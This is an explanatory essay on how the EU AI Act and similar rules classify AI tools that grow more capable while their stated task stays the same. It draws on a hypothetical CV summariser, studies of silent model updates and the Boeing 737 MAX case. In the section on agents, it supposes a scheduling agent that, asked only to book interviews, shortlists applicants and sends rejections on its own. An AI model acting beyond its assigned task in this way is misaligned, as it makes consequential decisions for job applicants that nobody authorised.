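# How AI Regulation Handles Tools That Grow More Capable at the Same Task

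## How rules sort AI tools, and what it means for a tool to outgrow its category

Most laws on artificial intelligence (AI) sort tools into categories and attach heavier duties to some than to others. Under the European Union's AI Act, which entered into force in August 2024, a company that sells a program for ranking job applicants will have to document it, manage its risks and provide for human oversight. A company that sells a spam filter has almost no duties under the Act, even if the two programs use much the same technology.

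A company works out its product's category before the product goes on sale. It can later replace the model inside with a far stronger one and keep the same name, price and description. Capability drift means that a tool becomes able to do more while its stated task stays the same. If the drift goes far enough, the tool may no longer belong in its original category. Whether anyone finds out depends on what the rule measures and when someone has to measure it again.

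### Why regulators use categories and proxies

The main argument for sorting AI tools is that it keeps legal duties in proportion to risk. In *Truly Risk-based Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, Ebers (2024) uses the legal scholar Cary Coglianese's list of four possible aims for a regulator: eliminate all risk, reduce it to an acceptable level, reduce it until the cost becomes unbearable, or balance the reduction against the cost. Ebers places the AI Act in the last group. EU treaty law bars the Union from doing more than its objectives require, so heavy duties for every spam filter would be hard to justify. Sorting also lets an authority with few inspectors focus on the products most likely to hurt someone.

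Risk is hard to write into a statute. The Act defines it as the probability of harm combined with its severity, and nobody can observe either directly in a new product. Some harms, such as an unfair rejection by an employer, don't even have an agreed unit of measurement. Legislators therefore use a proxy, something that a company or an inspector can observe and that tends to rise and fall with risk.

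The AI Act's main proxy for risk is a system's intended purpose, which is the use its provider specifies in instructions, sales material and technical documents. Intended purpose is easy to check because it is written down before the first sale. It also helps indicate risk because harm depends heavily on setting. A misread date, for example, matters more in a visa file than in a music library. Another proxy is a tool's influence on human decisions. The same text tool can tidy an employer's files or settle who gets an interview, and only its effect on the decision separates the two cases. Influence is harder to observe than purpose because it depends partly on what people do with the output.

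Neither proxy suits a general-purpose AI model, which can do many different tasks and be built into many products. For these models, legislators have turned to training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) used to train the model. Developers plan this number carefully for technical and financial reasons, according to *Frontier AI Regulation* (2023), a proposal for rules on the most advanced models. The figure is therefore available early. However, *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "a very imperfect proxy for a model's risk" and recommends using it only to pick out models that deserve closer scrutiny, not to decide whether a risky activity may go ahead. *From Principles to Rules* (2024) likewise treats existing compute thresholds as an initial filter. The EU's legislators were also cautious, describing compute in the Act's preamble (*Recital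 111*, on the AI Act Service Desk) as "one of the relevant approximations for model capabilities".

Schuett (2019), in *Defining the scope of AI regulations*, proposed basing legal definitions on the main causes of risk, including capabilities, applications and technical approaches. Regulating capability directly, rather than approximating it, is difficult because a rule has to sort products before they reach the market, and according to the same recital, people may understand the full range of a model's capabilities better after that. Instead of sorting tools, Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, want statutes on the most advanced AI to cover large developers, whatever their particular models or uses.

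To work as a rule, a proxy also needs a threshold and a trigger. The threshold is the line, set as a number or in words, that decides whether a tool falls into a stricter category. A trigger is an event, such as a major update or a set date, that obliges someone to check the tool's category or safety again. For a tool that changes after sale, triggers matter as much as thresholds, which legislators tend to argue about at length.

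### The EU AI Act's tiers

The European Commission, the EU's executive, describes four levels of risk in the Act. The highest level consists of nine banned practices, including social scoring and, from December 2026, apps that generate sexual images of people without their consent. The second level, high-risk systems, is the most heavily regulated lawful category. A system is high-risk if it is a regulated product, or a safety component of one, that needs an outside body's check before sale. It is also high-risk if its intended purpose matches a use in the Act's Annex III, a closed list covering eight areas that include employment, education and border control, though the Act exempts some listed systems that have no material influence on a decision. Providers, which develop systems and put them on the market, must manage risks, control data quality, keep logs and carry out a conformity assessment,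 the check that a product meets EU requirements before anyone sells or uses it. Deployers, which use the systems, must ensure human oversight and monitoring. The third level requires disclosure, so that a person talking to a chatbot knows it is a machine. All other systems, which the Commission considers the vast majority of AI systems in the EU, face no new rules. In addition to the four levels, the Act has rules for general-purpose models that have applied since August 2025.

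The high-risk duties will not apply until 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in Annex III and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment to the Act, postponed them from 2 August 2026 and 2 August 2027 because technical standards and national authorities were running late. The amendment also clarified a grace period that matters for tools that change over time. If a provider lawfully puts a high-risk system on the market before the duties begin, it may keep selling that type and model with no new obligations until the design changes significantly.

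### Regulated medical devices

Medical-device law is older and rests on a similar idea. In both the United States and the EU, software becomes a medical device when its manufacturer intends it for a medical purpose, such as diagnosing or treating disease. US law calls this "intended use". The manufacturer must then meet safety requirements that get stricter with the device's risk class, and for many devices an authority or an outside body must agree before sale. An app that stores a user's weight or pulse, or gives nutrition tips, generally falls outside these rules, as Ebers notes, even though poor advice can still hurt someone. In the EU, a device that contains AI and needs an outside assessment also counts as high-risk under the AI Act. The National Law Review therefore lists medical devices among the products with the later date, 2 August 2028.

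### A running example: the CV summariser

A hypothetical company sells recruiters a program called "CV summariser". A recruiter uploads the job advertisement and the applications, and gets back a few lines on each applicant. The program's name, sales page and instructions never change.

Version 1 extracts dates and degrees and lists them in a fixed order. Version 2 writes a short paragraph of ordinary prose about each person. Version 3 runs on a much stronger model. A reader can tell from its summaries who fits the job, even though they contain no score, ranking or recommendation. One summary begins with the candidate's six years running payroll at a hospital about the size of the one that is hiring. Another mentions a career in retail "with some exposure to payroll". A recruiter who reads twenty of these comes away with a shortlist in mind, and would struggle to explain where it came from.

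The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), which are not binding, give examples close to both ends of this series. They class a system as high-risk if it assesses how well a candidate's experience matches the job description, but not if it recognises and organises the information in CVs so that recruiters can search it in a database. The Commission also reads "evaluating candidates" broadly, to include qualitative judgements as well as scores. Version 1 looks like the exempt example. Version 3 looks a good deal like the high-risk one, although its vendor could plausibly say that it only summarises CVs. Version 2 is harder to classify, because choosing which facts go into a paragraph is already a judgement of sorts.

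### Three ways for a category to stop fitting

Let $x$ be whatever a rule measures and $T$ the threshold at which its stricter duties apply. For a rule about purpose, $x$ is a description, and reaching $T$ means matching an entry on a list. Legislators care about risk, $R(c,u)$, which depends on the tool's capability $c$ and its use $u$: how many decisions it informs, how far people rely on it, and who is harmed when it is wrong. Let $R^*$ be the level of risk at which they want the stricter duties to begin. The rule works as long as the tools with $R \ge R^*$ are roughly the same as those with $x \ge T$.

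However, nobody measures $x$ continuously. The category on file is based on the value of $x$ at the last check, and nobody has to check again unless a trigger requires it.

A *missed rise in risk* happens when a tool's capability and risk grow but $x$ does not change. Suppose a crude rule sorted tools only by their product descriptions. "Summarises CVs" is true of both version 1, which copies out dates, and version 3, which shapes shortlists, so $x$ is the same for both. The vendor would have broken no rule, and more frequent checks would not help, because the description would be the same each time. Regulators could catch the rise in risk only by measuring something other than the description.

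An *unnoticed crossing* is a different fault, in which the tool passes the threshold but nothing triggers a check. Suppose now that the rule measures influence on the hiring decision, and that version 3 has plainly crossed the line. The vendor assessed version 1 and filed the result, but did not reassess the tool after later releases, which were all routine updates. The think tank CERRE warns in *Rules for High-Risk AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026) that a routine update or a new dataset might move a system into the high-risk category. The Act does require a new assessment after a "substantial modification", but that concept applies to systems already classed as high-risk, which version 1 was not. Here an honest check would settle the matter in an afternoon. Until someone makes one, the vendor may be breaking the law without knowing it, and a regulator who relies on the file will not know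 either.

In an *outdated threshold*, the problem is $T$, which stays fixed while the technology improves, until it no longer separates the tools it was meant to separate. Compute thresholds are the clearest example. *Frontier AI Regulation* explains that better algorithms get more capability from the same number of operations, so a model below a fixed threshold becomes more likely each year to have dangerous capabilities. Suppose a worrying capability takes 100 units of compute when the law passes, the threshold is set at that level, and the compute required halves every year. After three years, 12.5 units are enough, and any model trained with between 12.5 and 100 units can have the capability while staying under the threshold. EU legislators foresaw this problem and wrote in Recital 111 that the threshold should be adjusted over time. In the United States, recent changes in administrative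 law are an obstacle to updating regulatory definitions quickly, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"*.

A line between categories can also become too strict as tools improve. A hiring law written in the days of version 1 might put every tool that can write its own sentences in the strict category, because only the most powerful tools could do so at the time. If even the cheapest formatting aid could write sentences a few years later, it would then be regulated exactly like version 3, and inspectors would waste time on it.

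Real rules can have more than one of these faults at once. The AI Act classifies hiring tools first by purpose and then by influence. Depending on how one reads the vendor's sales material, version 3 could be a missed rise in risk, because its stated purpose was never on the list, or an unnoticed crossing, because its purpose was on the list and the exemption that covered version 1 no longer applies. The first calls for a change in the law, while the second only calls for someone to check the tool against the existing rules.

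### When the more capable tool is the safer one

Greater capability can also reduce risk. Version 1 might misread a CV with two columns, or drop a degree whose title it does not recognise, and the applicant would then not appear in the recruiter's search. Version 3 would probably read both correctly. If such errors cause most of the harm, $R$ falls as $c$ rises, and duties that delay version 3 keep employers using the worse product for longer.

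Ebers makes this complaint more generally, arguing that the AI Act counts the harms that AI systems may cause but leaves out their benefits, including what is lost by not using them. Under EU medical-device law, by contrast, a manufacturer may justify some risks by showing that the device's benefits outweigh them. Ebers gives the example of systems whose workings nobody can fully explain. Some are considerably more accurate than transparent ones, and it is unclear whether the AI Act permits more opacity in exchange for accuracy. A technology trade association supported the paper, but the point about benefits seems logically right to me regardless.

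The calculation also depends on how many of the tool's errors people catch. Suppose that version 1 gets 5 CVs in 100 wrong and recruiters, who know its limits, catch 4 of the 5. Version 3 gets 1 in 100 wrong and recruiters, who have come to trust it, catch none. With either version, one applicant in 100 suffers an uncorrected error. These numbers are invented, and whether recruiters really stop checking is an empirical question. But a vendor's accuracy figures alone can't determine the tool's category, because $u$ can change along with $c$.

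The effects of a mistaken classification also depend on its direction. The Commission stresses in its draft that high-risk status is not a ban. If a safe tool lands in the stricter category, its vendor faces more paperwork and delay, and some of that burden reaches employers and applicants. If a risky tool stays in the lighter category, the harm falls on applicants, who may never learn why nobody called them. That is a reason to check a tool again when its capability jumps, but not to decide the result in advance. A new check could equally find that a category has become too strict. The Act allows for that for whole uses, since the Commission may, under certain conditions, remove a use from the high-risk list as well as add one.

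## How a tool gains capability while its task stays the same

A company that sells a tool like the CV summariser often rents the language model from a larger developer. The vendor's program sends each CV, with instructions and any other material the model needs, to the developer's servers through an API (a connection between programs) and shows recruiters the text that comes back. Anyone who changes the model, the instructions or the extra material changes the tool. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026), a survey of how AI companies disclose such changes, notes that governance frameworks focus mainly on the model, although many changes happen in the system around it.

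### Swapping or retraining the model

A vendor can swap the model behind its tool by changing the model name in its code. For the CV summariser, moving from version 2 to version 3 could take a one-line edit. The vendor would know about the change, but recruiters would notice only that the summaries were better written.

The model behind a tool can also change without the vendor doing anything. Developers offer some models under a general name, or alias, which points to whichever version they currently recommend. Abraham and Bucknall found that the Chinese developer DeepSeek kept the alias "deepseek-chat" in service from May 2024 while the model behind it changed across ten documented releases in nineteen months. A vendor that requested "deepseek-chat" throughout would have sold several different models without changing its own code. Vendors can avoid this by requesting a fixed version, which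 engineers call pinning. All nine developers in the survey offered versioned names, but only two published a central list of which version each alias currently pointed to.

Retraining changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine its output. A cheaper option is fine-tuning, in which the developer or vendor continues training the model on a smaller set of examples. Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025) note in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* that fine-tuning in one domain affects a model's answers in others. A vendor that fine-tunes on payroll CVs might therefore also change how the tool describes nurses.

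An early and much-cited measurement of such changes dates from 2023. Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023), in *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, gave the same questions to the March and June versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, the OpenAI models then behind ChatGPT. One test asked whether each of 1,000 numbers was prime, and half of them were. Another asked how many "happy" numbers lay in a short interval. (A number is happy if repeatedly replacing it with the sum of its squared digits eventually gives 1.)

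| Test | Model | Correct, March 2023 | Correct, June 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prime or not | GPT-4 | 84.0% | 51.1% |
| Prime or not | GPT-3.5 | 49.6% | 76.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-4 | 83.6% | 35.2% |
| Happy numbers | GPT-3.5 | 30.6% | 48.2% |

On the same two tasks, one model got much worse between versions and the other got much better. Chance is unlikely to explain this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that when the same version was asked questions again, its answers differed only 2.8% and 7.0% of the time.

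GPT-4's lower score on the prime test, though, may reflect a changed habit rather than any loss of mathematical ability. The June version said that almost every number was not prime, which scores about 50% when half the numbers are not prime. Its average answer also shrank from 638 characters to 4, because it no longer wrote out its working when the prompt asked for it. The change would still be a problem for a business that relied on the answers. OpenAI offered the two versions separately, so it did not secretly replace one with the other under the same name.

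### More computation for each answer

The prime test also shows how much a model can improve with no change to its weights. When Chen and colleagues asked the March version of GPT-4 for only a yes or no, it got 59.6% of the answers right. When they told it to think step by step, it got 84.0%. A language model does a round of computation for every piece of text it produces, so it uses more computation on an answer when it writes out the steps. The same instruction raised the June version's score only from 51.0% to 51.1%, because that version skipped the steps.

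Developers have since made this kind of reasoning a main route to better models. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (Caputo, 2025) describes it as an alternative to ever larger training runs. This creates a problem for laws that measure models by their training compute. A developer can raise the default amount of reasoning, or a vendor can pay for more. The vendor may notice a higher bill. A recruiter might notice that summaries take a few seconds longer, but probably wouldn't realize that the tool had changed.

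### New tools, data and instructions

A vendor can also make a tool more capable without changing the model. It can add a search function that finds relevant documents and inserts them into the model's input, connect the model to other programs, or store notes from earlier sessions. Suppose the CV summariser's vendor connects it to an employer's records of past hires. The tool's summaries can now mention that an applicant's career resembles those of the three best payroll managers the company has had. A test of the model alone would give the same score before and after the connection. If the employer's own IT department makes the connection, the vendor may not know how much more capable its product has become.

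The easiest change is to the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before any user's text. By replacing "list the main facts in this CV" with "describe the experience most relevant to the advertised job", the vendor may be able to make most of the upgrade from version 2 to version 3 in an afternoon. Outsiders generally can't read these prompts. Chauvin and colleagues report that three times in 2025, users of the social network X received a version of the chatbot Grok with a modified system prompt. Two of the changes were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

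Companies that host other developers' models can change settings too. Microsoft's Azure service applies by default a content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so the same GPT-5 model behaves differently on each. A host can also run a model at lower numerical precision, which saves money but can affect the output. Of the seven hosts that Abraham and Bucknall examined, only Together AI disclosed the precision it used for each model.

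### How outsiders can detect a change

A language model assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of one. Some APIs report the logarithms of the highest probabilities, and Chauvin and colleagues used these to check for changes. Every hour for more than four months in 2025, they sent the single letter "x" to 189 endpoints, each a particular model at a particular provider, and recorded the log probabilities for the first token of the reply. The values fluctuate even when nobody has changed anything, so the researchers compared averages from two successive 24-hour periods:

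$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

Here $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$ are the average log probabilities of token $i$ in the two periods, and $n$ is the number of different tokens that appeared. They flagged a change only when $S$ was above 1.0 and at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

The researchers found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. All but three involved open-weight models, which anyone can download, so users might expect them to stay the same. OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed none, so the model behind a fixed name can remain unchanged. None of the four providers the researchers contacted would give details of a change, though one, Nebius AI, said it made changes regularly.

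Checking one endpoint hourly with this method costs about $0.14 a year at GPT-4.1's prices, while repeating a 100-question algebra test as often would cost $332. However, the method doesn't show whether the model got better or worse, or whether only the hardware changed, so someone still has to test what the tool now does. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes such a test by Kirgis and colleagues, who tested ChatGPT-5 twice, two months apart, under the same API name. They found that the balance of harmful to helpful behaviour in long conversations had reversed.

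*RADE* (2026), a proposal for running language models safely, suggests a simple statistic for comparing successive versions of a system:

$$D_{t,t+1} = \Pr\left[g_t(x) \neq g_{t+1}(x)\right]$$

Here $g_t(x)$ is the type of outcome that version $t$ produces for request $x$, such as an answer, a refusal or a referral to a human. $D$ is the share of requests for which the type changes. For the CV summariser, $D$ would be zero at every update, because all three versions respond to every CV with a summary. *RADE* acknowledges that $D$ misses changes in content and recommends also scoring whether answers are correct. That might not be enough for the summariser, since versions 1 and 3 could both summarise a CV without error. A better test would give people only the summaries and measure how often they agree on whom to interview.

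### The Boeing 737 MAX

Regulators have missed a tool's gain in power even when they had engineers, test flights and a formal process for approving changes. The Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS) was flight-control software on the Boeing 737 MAX. In manual flight, if sensor readings indicated that the aircraft's nose was too high relative to the oncoming air, MCAS pushed it down by moving the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail.

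In the original design, MCAS worked only at higher speeds and could move the stabiliser by at most 0.6 degrees, according to the House Transportation Committee's *Final Committee Report*. In March 2016, a year before the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) certified the aircraft, Boeing extended MCAS to lower speeds because test pilots had found that the aircraft handled poorly near a stall at those speeds. Boeing also raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. These changes would hardly have altered a one-line description of what MCAS was for.

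Boeing had rated an MCAS failure as a "major" hazard, less serious than "hazardous" or "catastrophic". The SCSC Newsletter (2021) attributes the rating partly to the 0.6-degree limit on stabilizer movement at high speed. According to AirlineRatings' account of the investigators' findings, Boeing did not test the full 2.5-degree movement at low speed in a flight simulator, or look at what would happen if MCAS activated repeatedly, because of the rating. The international Joint Authorities Technical Review's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) found that the safety assessments did not consistently keep up with the changes to MCAS. Indonesia's final accident report, quoted in the Anchorage Daily News (2019), says the higher limit "caused a much greater movement of the stabilizer" than the original assessment specified.

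In October 2018, faulty sensor data made MCAS activate more than 20 times on Lion Air flight 610, which crashed and killed 189 people. In March 2019, faulty data again set off MCAS on an Ethiopian Airlines 737 MAX, which crashed and killed 157. The Indonesian report on the Lion Air crash also blamed the airline's maintenance work, its pilots and a component supplier.

The FAA's flight-test staff knew about the redesign. Boeing told the House Transportation Committee that it had informed the FAA on numerous occasions and that FAA staff had watched the expanded MCAS in test flights. But key certification engineers and the people who approved the level of pilot training told the US transportation department's inspector general that they did not know about the redesign, the Los Angeles Times reported in *Boeing failed to fully disclose key changes to 737 Max, report finds* (2020). According to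 the committee, Boeing managers approved the redesign at 8:00 on 30 March 2016. At 11:16 the 737's chief technical pilot emailed an FAA official for permission to remove MCAS from the flight crew's manual, and the official, unaware of the redesign, agreed. The committee could not determine whether the pilot knew about it either.

Boeing's description of the software also mattered. In 2013 its employees agreed to describe MCAS to outsiders as an addition to Speed Trim, an existing function. One of them wrote that emphasising that MCAS was new might bring "greater certification and training impact".

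The FAA also had a rule for design changes, the Changed Product Rule, which requires a manufacturer to show that the changed parts of an approved aircraft, and the areas they affect, meet the applicable safety standards. The Joint Authorities Technical Review concluded that Boeing and the FAA had followed the process, and that it worked for separate changes but not for their cumulative effects or their effects on the crew. The Department of Transportation's inspector general has recommended updating the rule and still lists that recommendation as open. Experts told a committee set up by the transportation secretary that certifying the MAX as an entirely new aircraft would not have brought closer scrutiny, though the House committee thought it might have.

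Boeing made this change before it delivered the first aircraft, and it knew exactly what it had altered. A vendor may not know that its supplier has updated a model.

### What makes drift silent

Buyers of AI tools usually have less information than the FAA did. The CV summariser keeps its name and price, and its sales page is still accurate. Release notes don't help much, even for vendors. Eight of the nine developers in Abraham and Bucknall's survey published them, but the notes covered new models and prices more reliably than changes to existing models, and only two developers flagged changes that affected safety. None of the seven developers that ran both an API and a chatbot disclosed which dated version the chatbot was using.

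Many of the developers publish detailed safety tests, but none gave outsiders a way to verify that the model they were using was the one tested. One person scored the survey and a co-author checked the evidence, so individual scores may be wrong. The obstacle doesn't seem to be technical, since Replicate, one of the hosts, labels each version with a code computed from its contents, and anyone who notes the code can later confirm that the version is the same.

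Without that kind of notice, buyers have to test for themselves. *Test Before You Deploy* (2026) proposes that companies building on a hosted model test each update before adopting it and block any that fail. To do this, they must know that an update is coming and be able to stay on the old version while they test. An employer that buys a finished tool may have neither the warning nor the option to wait. It could still keep thirty old applications, run them through the tool every few months and see whether recruiters pick the same people. But employers tend to investigate software when someone complains about it, and more useful summaries are unlikely to prompt complaints.

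## Rules based on intended purpose

When the Commission proposed the AI Act in 2021, it tied the high-risk category to what a system is for. The Council of the EU and the European Parliament later added a chapter on general-purpose models. According to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025), a summary last updated in October 2026, the final law regulates AI systems by the risks they pose and general-purpose models by their capabilities. The CV summariser is a system, even though it runs on a general-purpose model, so its vendor has to consider its intended purpose first.

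### From a description to a category

The provider first checks whether its product is an AI system. Under Article 3(1), an AI system infers from its input how to generate outputs such as predictions, recommendations or decisions. Much ordinary software does not do this and falls outside the Act.

The provider sets a system's intended purpose, which under Article 3(12) of the EU AI Act includes the specific context and conditions of use. The provider's instructions, sales material, statements and technical documentation all count, so it can't rely on a narrow purpose in the manual if its brochure advertises broader uses. The Act has a separate term, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", for uses outside the intended purpose that a provider could have expected.

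The provider then compares the purpose with Annex III, as Article 6(2) requires. The annex has eight areas: biometrics; critical infrastructure; education and vocational training; employment; essential private and public services; law enforcement; migration, asylum and border control; and the administration of justice and democratic processes. A system in one of these areas is high-risk under Annex III only if its purpose includes at least one of the specific uses listed there. In employment, one entry covers recruitment and selection, in particular targeting job advertisements, analysing and filtering applications, and evaluating candidates. Another covers the management of people already at work, including promotion, dismissal and monitoring. An HR department may well also use software that tracks what people say online about the company as an employer, but the European Commission places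 that software outside the recruitment entry.

One intended purpose listed in Annex III of the EU AI Act is enough to place a system in the high-risk category, even if it has many other purposes. The list is closed, so a dangerous use missing from it is not covered until the Commission adds it. A system with a listed purpose may still be exempt under Article 6(3) if it does not materially influence decisions.

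The provider does all this itself, before the first sale or use, and national market surveillance authorities supervise the result.

### Why better performance doesn't change the category

Let $P$ be the set of uses that the provider specifies and $L$ the set of uses in Annex III. Leaving the exemption aside,

$$\text{high-risk} \iff P \cap L \neq \varnothing$$

This condition doesn't depend on capability. A tool for ranking job applicants is high-risk whether it is nearly always right or barely better than chance. A tool that answers employees' questions about the holiday policy stays outside the high-risk category however well it reasons, as long as its provider sells it for that purpose. Having a person check the output doesn't change the classification at this stage either. The European Commission calls a match between a system's intended purpose and the list of high-risk uses "the only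 relevant determinant" and treats human oversight as a requirement for high-risk systems.

The Commission applies the same logic to software for evaluating suppliers' bids. Some suppliers are self-employed, and Annex III covers choosing among self-employed people as well as hiring staff. According to the Commission, the software isn't high-risk merely because it could in theory evaluate a sole trader's offer, as long as using it doesn't in practice amount to selecting or evaluating the person instead of the proposal. A crude tool that compares prices would easily meet that condition, but a more capable one might infer from the writing how organised and experienced the bidder is, and a buyer could end up choosing people on that basis. A tool's actual effect therefore matters a little even under rules based on intended purpose, though the Commission makes this point in a footnote about a special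 case.

For most specialised tools, capability drift leaves $P$ as it was, so any growth in risk is a missed rise in risk.

### Where capability enters

The condition is harder to apply to a general-purpose AI system, such as a workplace chatbot, because no provider could list all its uses. In its draft guidelines of May 2026, the European Commission proposes to treat the intended purpose of such a system as including high-risk uses if the provider presents it as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit it or exclude those uses. This applies in particular where the uses are "feasible and reasonably foreseeable given the system's functionalities and capabilities".

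For a broadly marketed system, the purpose therefore becomes roughly

$$P = F(c) \setminus E$$

where $F(c)$ is the set of uses that are feasible and foreseeable at capability $c$, and $E$ is the set that the provider has effectively excluded. An assistant that can handle only two pages of text at a time can't compare forty applications with a job advertisement. If a later version can, and the provider sells it to whole companies, then $F(c)$ has grown to include a listed use. The product can become high-risk without anyone editing the sales page.

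Providers can respond by enlarging $E$, but the Commission wants the limits to be clear, concrete and consistent across all of a provider's materials. A disclaimer in the terms of service is not enough if the provider's examples or general positioning promote the use that it disclaims. For example, a vendor that forbids use for hiring decisions in its terms, but shows a recruiter comparing CVs in its advertising, has not excluded that use.

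This reading fits a little awkwardly with the definition in Article 3(12), because a foreseeable use outside the intended purpose is supposed to be misuse, yet here foreseeability helps to bring a use inside that purpose. The two can be reconciled if the intended purpose depends on how the provider markets the product. A provider that describes a narrow job may then treat other uses as misuse, while one that offers its product for any use has to accept responsibility for all of them. That seems fair to customers. But a provider could still argue in court that it never specified hiring as a use, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the point. If the Commission's reading stands, many ordinary office assistants would be high-risk unless their providers wrote careful exclusions.

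The guidelines are also late. The Commission had to issue them by 2 February 2026, according to Arendt's *AI Act*, a law firm's timeline, but it does not appear to have adopted a final version by early December. The consultation on the draft closed on 23 July, and EU AI Regulation Decoded's *Draft high risk guidelines* (2026), a newsletter article, gives the end of 2026 as the target for adoption.

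Specialised tools can also change category when they gain a function. The Commission discusses a program that writes job descriptions. If a recruiter supplies the tasks and required qualifications and the program only turns them into prose, the Commission would exempt it. If the program works out the qualifications itself from a high-level description of the post, the Commission would class it as high-risk, because those requirements help decide who has a chance of getting the job. A vendor could sell both versions as "writes job descriptions", but the Commission asks providers to describe a system's functions as well as its use, and an honest description would show the difference. It would show much less if a program performed the same function with far better judgement.

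### When a customer changes the purpose

Customers can also use a product for a purpose its provider did not intend. Under Article 25(1)(c), a deployer, distributor or other third party that modifies the intended purpose of a system on the market, so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the obligations of a provider. The clause expressly includes general-purpose systems. An employer that changes a system's purpose in this way goes from having no high-risk duties to being responsible for risk management, documentation and a conformity assessment for a product that another company built.

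Suppose a haulage company with 300 employees subscribes to a general AI assistant to write emails and minutes. An HR officer pastes in nine applications and asks which candidate looks strongest. The answer is good, and within a few months the whole HR team works this way, though management never discussed it.

If the provider marketed the assistant for every department and every kind of work, then under the Commission's interpretation, its purpose included hiring from the start, and the provider should have treated it as high-risk before selling it. In that case, the haulage company has modified nothing and is only a deployer, with a deployer's duties of oversight and monitoring.

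If the original provider had clearly excluded hiring in all its materials, the company may have become the provider. That depends on what "modify the intended purpose" means. Under Article 3(12), the original provider's documents define the purpose, and the HR officer hasn't changed them. On a literal reading, only someone who issues new instructions or sells the product under a new description modifies its purpose, and the HR team is merely misusing the assistant. On a functional reading, using it regularly for a new purpose is enough. The functional reading is stronger where the use is organised, for example once the HR manager circulates a standard prompt for comparing candidates. On the literal reading, the clause would rarely apply to deployers, yet the European Commission lists them among those it can cover. It is harder to argue that one officer using the assistant on nine applications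 that afternoon made the company a provider. The Commission is preparing separate guidelines on Article 25, which may clarify what counts as modifying the purpose.

On either reading, the company has to notice what its staff are doing. They started because the assistant had become good enough to be worth asking, and there was no instruction in a release note or contract for the company to check. If the company did become a provider, it did so without noticing.

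### Agents that enter a high-risk area

The Commission assesses a product made of several AI systems as one system, so that providers cannot avoid the high-risk category by splitting it into harmless-looking modules. A vendor could not, for instance, sell one module that extracts skills from CVs, another that compares them with a job and a third that sorts a list, and then claim that none of them selects candidates. The same passage briefly extends this principle to AI agents, which carry out a task over many steps and choose the steps themselves, provided that their linked actions together serve "an intended high-risk purpose".

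Rules based on intended purpose are hard to apply when a tool does something nobody intended it to do. Suppose a provider sells an agent for booking interviews. The Commission would exempt a tool that only coordinates calendars and sends reminders, because its role is purely logistical. A manager gives the agent access to the recruitment inbox and tells it to arrange Thursday's interviews, but there are eleven applicants for six slots. An early version of the agent stops and reports the problem. A later version reads the CVs, invites the six applicants who fit the job best and sends rejections to the other five.

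The agent has drawn up a shortlist, which is a listed use, but it is hard to identify who gave it that purpose. The provider sold a scheduling tool. The manager asked for a schedule and may not have known how many people had applied. Article 25(1)(c) applies to companies and people who modify a purpose, and an agent can't take on a provider's obligations. Timing is also a problem because the provider assesses the system before putting it on the market, months or years before the agent works out its plan from what it finds in the inbox.

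Regulators could still apply the rules to many such cases. If the provider marketed the agent as able to take over any office task, the Commission's interpretation of broad marketing would cover selecting applicants. If the provider learned that its scheduling agent kept choosing between applicants and continued to advertise how smoothly it filled the calendar, an authority could reasonably say that selection had become part of the agent's intended purpose. The case is difficult when a narrowly marketed agent chooses between applicants for the first time. Its provider could prevent the problem by making the agent stop and ask whenever it would have to make such a choice, which would also be a much more concrete limit than a disclaimer.

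Official thinking on agents seems to be at an early stage. Uuk (2026), in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*, reports that members of the Act's Advisory Forum discussed agents as one possible subject for future work at a meeting on 16 November.

### The case for classifying by purpose

The main advantage of a purpose-based rule is that a company can apply it early. A start-up planning a product for landlords or schools can check Annex III before it writes any code, and the answer will be the same in every member state. A rule based on measured capability would make the company wait until it had something to test, and then perhaps test again after each update. The late guidelines have made the list less predictable than it could be, but most providers are not close to a borderline and can quickly tell whether the list covers their product.

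Rules based on purpose also apply regardless of the technology used. The entry on evaluating candidates covers a points formula that a system learned from old hiring data as well as a large language model, and it will cover whatever replaces language models, so legislators don't have to guess which technique will matter in ten years. The entry also covers weak systems, which can still do harm. A rule that regulated only highly capable systems would miss a weak ranking tool that rejects good applicants at random.

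Most importantly, purpose captures the setting in which a system operates. The European Commission justifies the recruitment entry by pointing to the imbalance of power and information between employers and candidates, which has nothing to do with how the software works. Its examples include several pairs of systems that could share most of their technology:

| Area | High-risk purpose | Similar purpose outside the category |
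|---|---|---|
| Employment | Ranking applicants for a recruiter | Ranking vacancies for an applicant |
| Essential services | Scoring an individual's credit | Scoring a company's credit |
| Biometrics | Finding a suspect's face in CCTV recordings by searching a database | Checking a traveller's face against the traveller's own passport |
| Law enforcement | Profiling people for the police in a criminal investigation | Detecting money laundering to meet an accounting firm's own legal duties |

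Regulators would have trouble using a capability test to distinguish the two sides of this table, because the same model could rank vacancies for an applicant and applicants for a recruiter. Only the second use can keep someone other than the user from getting a job.

### Who writes the description

A provider's duties depend on its own description of what its product is for. A company with a borderline product can try to avoid an expensive conformity assessment by choosing milder words, such as "organises" instead of "screens" or "highlights" instead of "recommends". US medical device law is open to a similar objection because it starts from the manufacturer's intended use.

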